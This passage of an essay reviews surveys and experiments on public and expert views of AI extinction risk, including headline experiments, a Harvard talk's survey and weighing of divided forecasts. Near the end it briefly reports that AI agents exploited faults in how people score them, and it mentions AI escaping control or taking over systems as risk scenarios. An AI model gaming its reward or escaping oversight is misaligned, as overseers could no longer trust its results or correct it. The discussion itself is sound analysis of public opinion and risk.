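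The question is one-sided, because Grace's team didn't ask how far people's *lack* of concern comes from misunderstanding. The UCL survey allows for both too much worry and too little. Company researchers were more likely than others to agree that members of the public worry too much about AI's risks. But researchers in companies, universities and the public sector were about equally likely to agree that most people do not understand the potential risks, and people who don't understand a risk may worry too little about it.

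Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* suggests that researchers are right that the public knows little about AI. In a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got an average of 48% right, about what they would get by guessing. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

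People's limited knowledge of AI doesn't show that ignorance makes them afraid. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. If daily users know no more than anybody else, knowledge can't be what reassures them. They may have found AI useful, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. In YouGov's March survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, about the same as the 41% among all Americans. Working in the industry doesn't seem to ease that concern, though many people in it have never trained a model.

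O'Donovan and colleagues warn against attributing public mistrust of a technology to ignorance. Scientists and policymakers have often done this, but social research has found the explanation flawed. A person who knows nothing about neural networks can still judge correctly that a company will cut corners.

### Can warnings or films change people's minds?

Critics of extinction warnings fear that the warnings distract from harms that are already happening. Tim van Erven's complaint about a "smokescreen" expressed this fear. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Participants then rated how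 concerned they were about various dangers.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In every condition, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

Different risks may still compete for attention. A survey respondent can tick "very concerned" for ten dangers, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee has limited time. Van Erven's complaint was at least partly about this scarcity, which a survey experiment can't measure. Reading a few headlines once is also unlike years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that fear of extinction doesn't crowd out people's other fears, but much weaker evidence about its effect on politics.

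An hour of argument can change people's views more than a headline can, at least for an evening. On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue the case of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and could match the two sets of answers for 89 people.

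*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. That 20-point rise makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move from the middle of one range (40% to 60%) to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

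Of the 35 who did change, 29 went up and six went down, and the newcomers changed most. If people who changed were equally likely to go either way, 29 or more would go up only about once in 17,000 times, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

| How much people had heard of the argument | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
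| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts is based on only two people, too few to support a conclusion. The pattern among the others makes sense, since people who already know an argument learn less from hearing it again.

Ruling out chance doesn't show that the arguments persuaded the audience. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. People who have just heard a talk may give the answer the speaker would like, even anonymously, and this speaker was one of the two people who ran the study. Forty people answered only the first survey. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise would be about four and a half points instead of six. The study also didn't survey the audience again a month later to see whether the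 change lasted.

The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement, but in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% did. An audience of those undergraduates might have reacted quite differently to Soares.

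Neither study isolates the effect of learning how far experts agree. An experiment could do this using two accurate survey results. One group would read that about half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar outcome, and another that about 3% name existential risk as their main worry. A third group would read both figures and a fourth neither. If the first two groups ended up far apart and the third in between, it would suggest that when newspapers print only one of the figures, public opinion depends heavily on which survey they report.

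The influence of films is harder to test, because almost everybody has already absorbed them. Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed the UK public for *"Scary Robots"* (2019) and found that 25% of respondents thought AI meant robots. They also described four hopeful and four frightening stories about AI, and only two of the eight caused more excitement than concern. This shows that the images are widespread and that people find them disturbing, but not that films caused the fear. Studios may make films about murderous machines because audiences already find the idea frightening.

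Films may shape how people talk about the danger of AI more than how much they fear it. *Terminator* came out in 1984, so it can't explain why concern has changed in recent years. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that concern is rising among young adults, and link it to jobs. If people thought mainly of killer robots, more of Quinnipiac's respondents should have chosen autonomous agents over human users. The films' effect on how people talk would still matter to researchers, because a listener who hears "AI might kill everyone" and thinks of a vengeful robot may dismiss the warning for a reason unrelated to the argument.

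### Whom people trust

Americans seem to believe AI executives' warnings without trusting the executives. In the Public First poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. These views are compatible, because people can believe a warning is sincere and still not want the person who gives it to stay in charge.

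In a separate CBS News poll, large majorities thought that AI companies encourage the use of AI to gain more power and to replace human workers. This suspicion could make warnings about AI more or less believable, depending on whether people think regulation would hurt or help the companies.

The public rates scientists above executives, but Dror Walter and colleagues, working with the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reported in 2025 that Americans saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was doubt about their prudence, in particular a belief that their work has unintended consequences. Similarly, 69.5% of respondents in the Wisconsin survey expect harmful unintended outcomes. Researchers who warn that AI may escape control are therefore in an awkward position, because their warnings confirm the concern that makes people doubt them.

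Politics also affects trust, though so far less than one might expect. Public First found that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, even though Trump has played down such fears. The split is wider over how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called them "very serious". If the parties move further apart, people may start to judge researchers by which party they appear to favor.

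### How to weigh experts who disagree

A reader without technical training can't settle whether LeCun or Russell is right by checking their mathematics, and counting heads doesn't help much when the heads are divided. The obvious compromise is to split the difference, but the result depends on how one does it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate, the sceptics ended with a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the worried group with 20%. If w is the chance that the worried group has it right, the reader's own estimate should be

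w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12%.

With w at one half, the combined estimate is about 10%. A reader who gives the sceptics 90% of the weight still gets about 2.1%, more than 17 times the sceptics' own figure. The higher estimate largely determines the result unless the reader is almost sure it is wrong. This is a fair reason to take a minority's warning seriously, but it also gives more influence to anyone who names an extreme probability, so experts should have to earn the weight they are given. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% would add about ten percentage points to the estimate of a reader who gave him a one-in-ten chance of being right.

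One way experts can earn the public's trust is with a record of accurate predictions. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, but people do have records of predicting how fast AI improves, and many of them underestimated it. By 2025, AI systems could win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had expected in 2021. Readers should probably give less weight to anyone who is reassuring mainly because they think powerful AI is far away. But being right about speed doesn't make someone right about danger. Both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate expected very capable AI this century, and they still disagreed about the danger.

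More modest predictions about behaviour can also be checked. In 2016 Amodei, Christiano and their colleagues expected agents to exploit faults in how people score them, and OpenAI's agents later made extensive efforts to do so. This is some evidence for the researchers' general account, but much weaker evidence for any particular probability that everyone will die, which depends on many further steps.

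Both sides have interests at stake, which is a reason to examine their arguments more closely, not to judge them by those interests alone. Leaving a well-paid job over a danger shows that a researcher sincerely believes in it, but the belief could still be wrong.

Expertise is narrower than the phrase "AI expert" implies. Sandkühler and colleagues note that their respondents may lack knowledge of the non-technical factors that will influence what happens. Someone who trains models can judge better than most whether a system is likely to learn the wrong goal. But security engineers are the people to ask whether a stolen or runaway system could take over a power grid, and biologists are the people to ask whether an engineered virus could kill everybody. A reader can reasonably trust a machine-learning researcher a good deal on the first question and hardly more than an educated stranger on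 the other two.

Two experts' estimates may also differ because they were asked different questions. The Harvard survey's question included the assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded", while ESPAI's question had no such condition. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if nobody restrains the companies and at 2% if governments do, and thinks the two cases equally likely. She would answer 30% in the Harvard survey and 16% in ESPAI.
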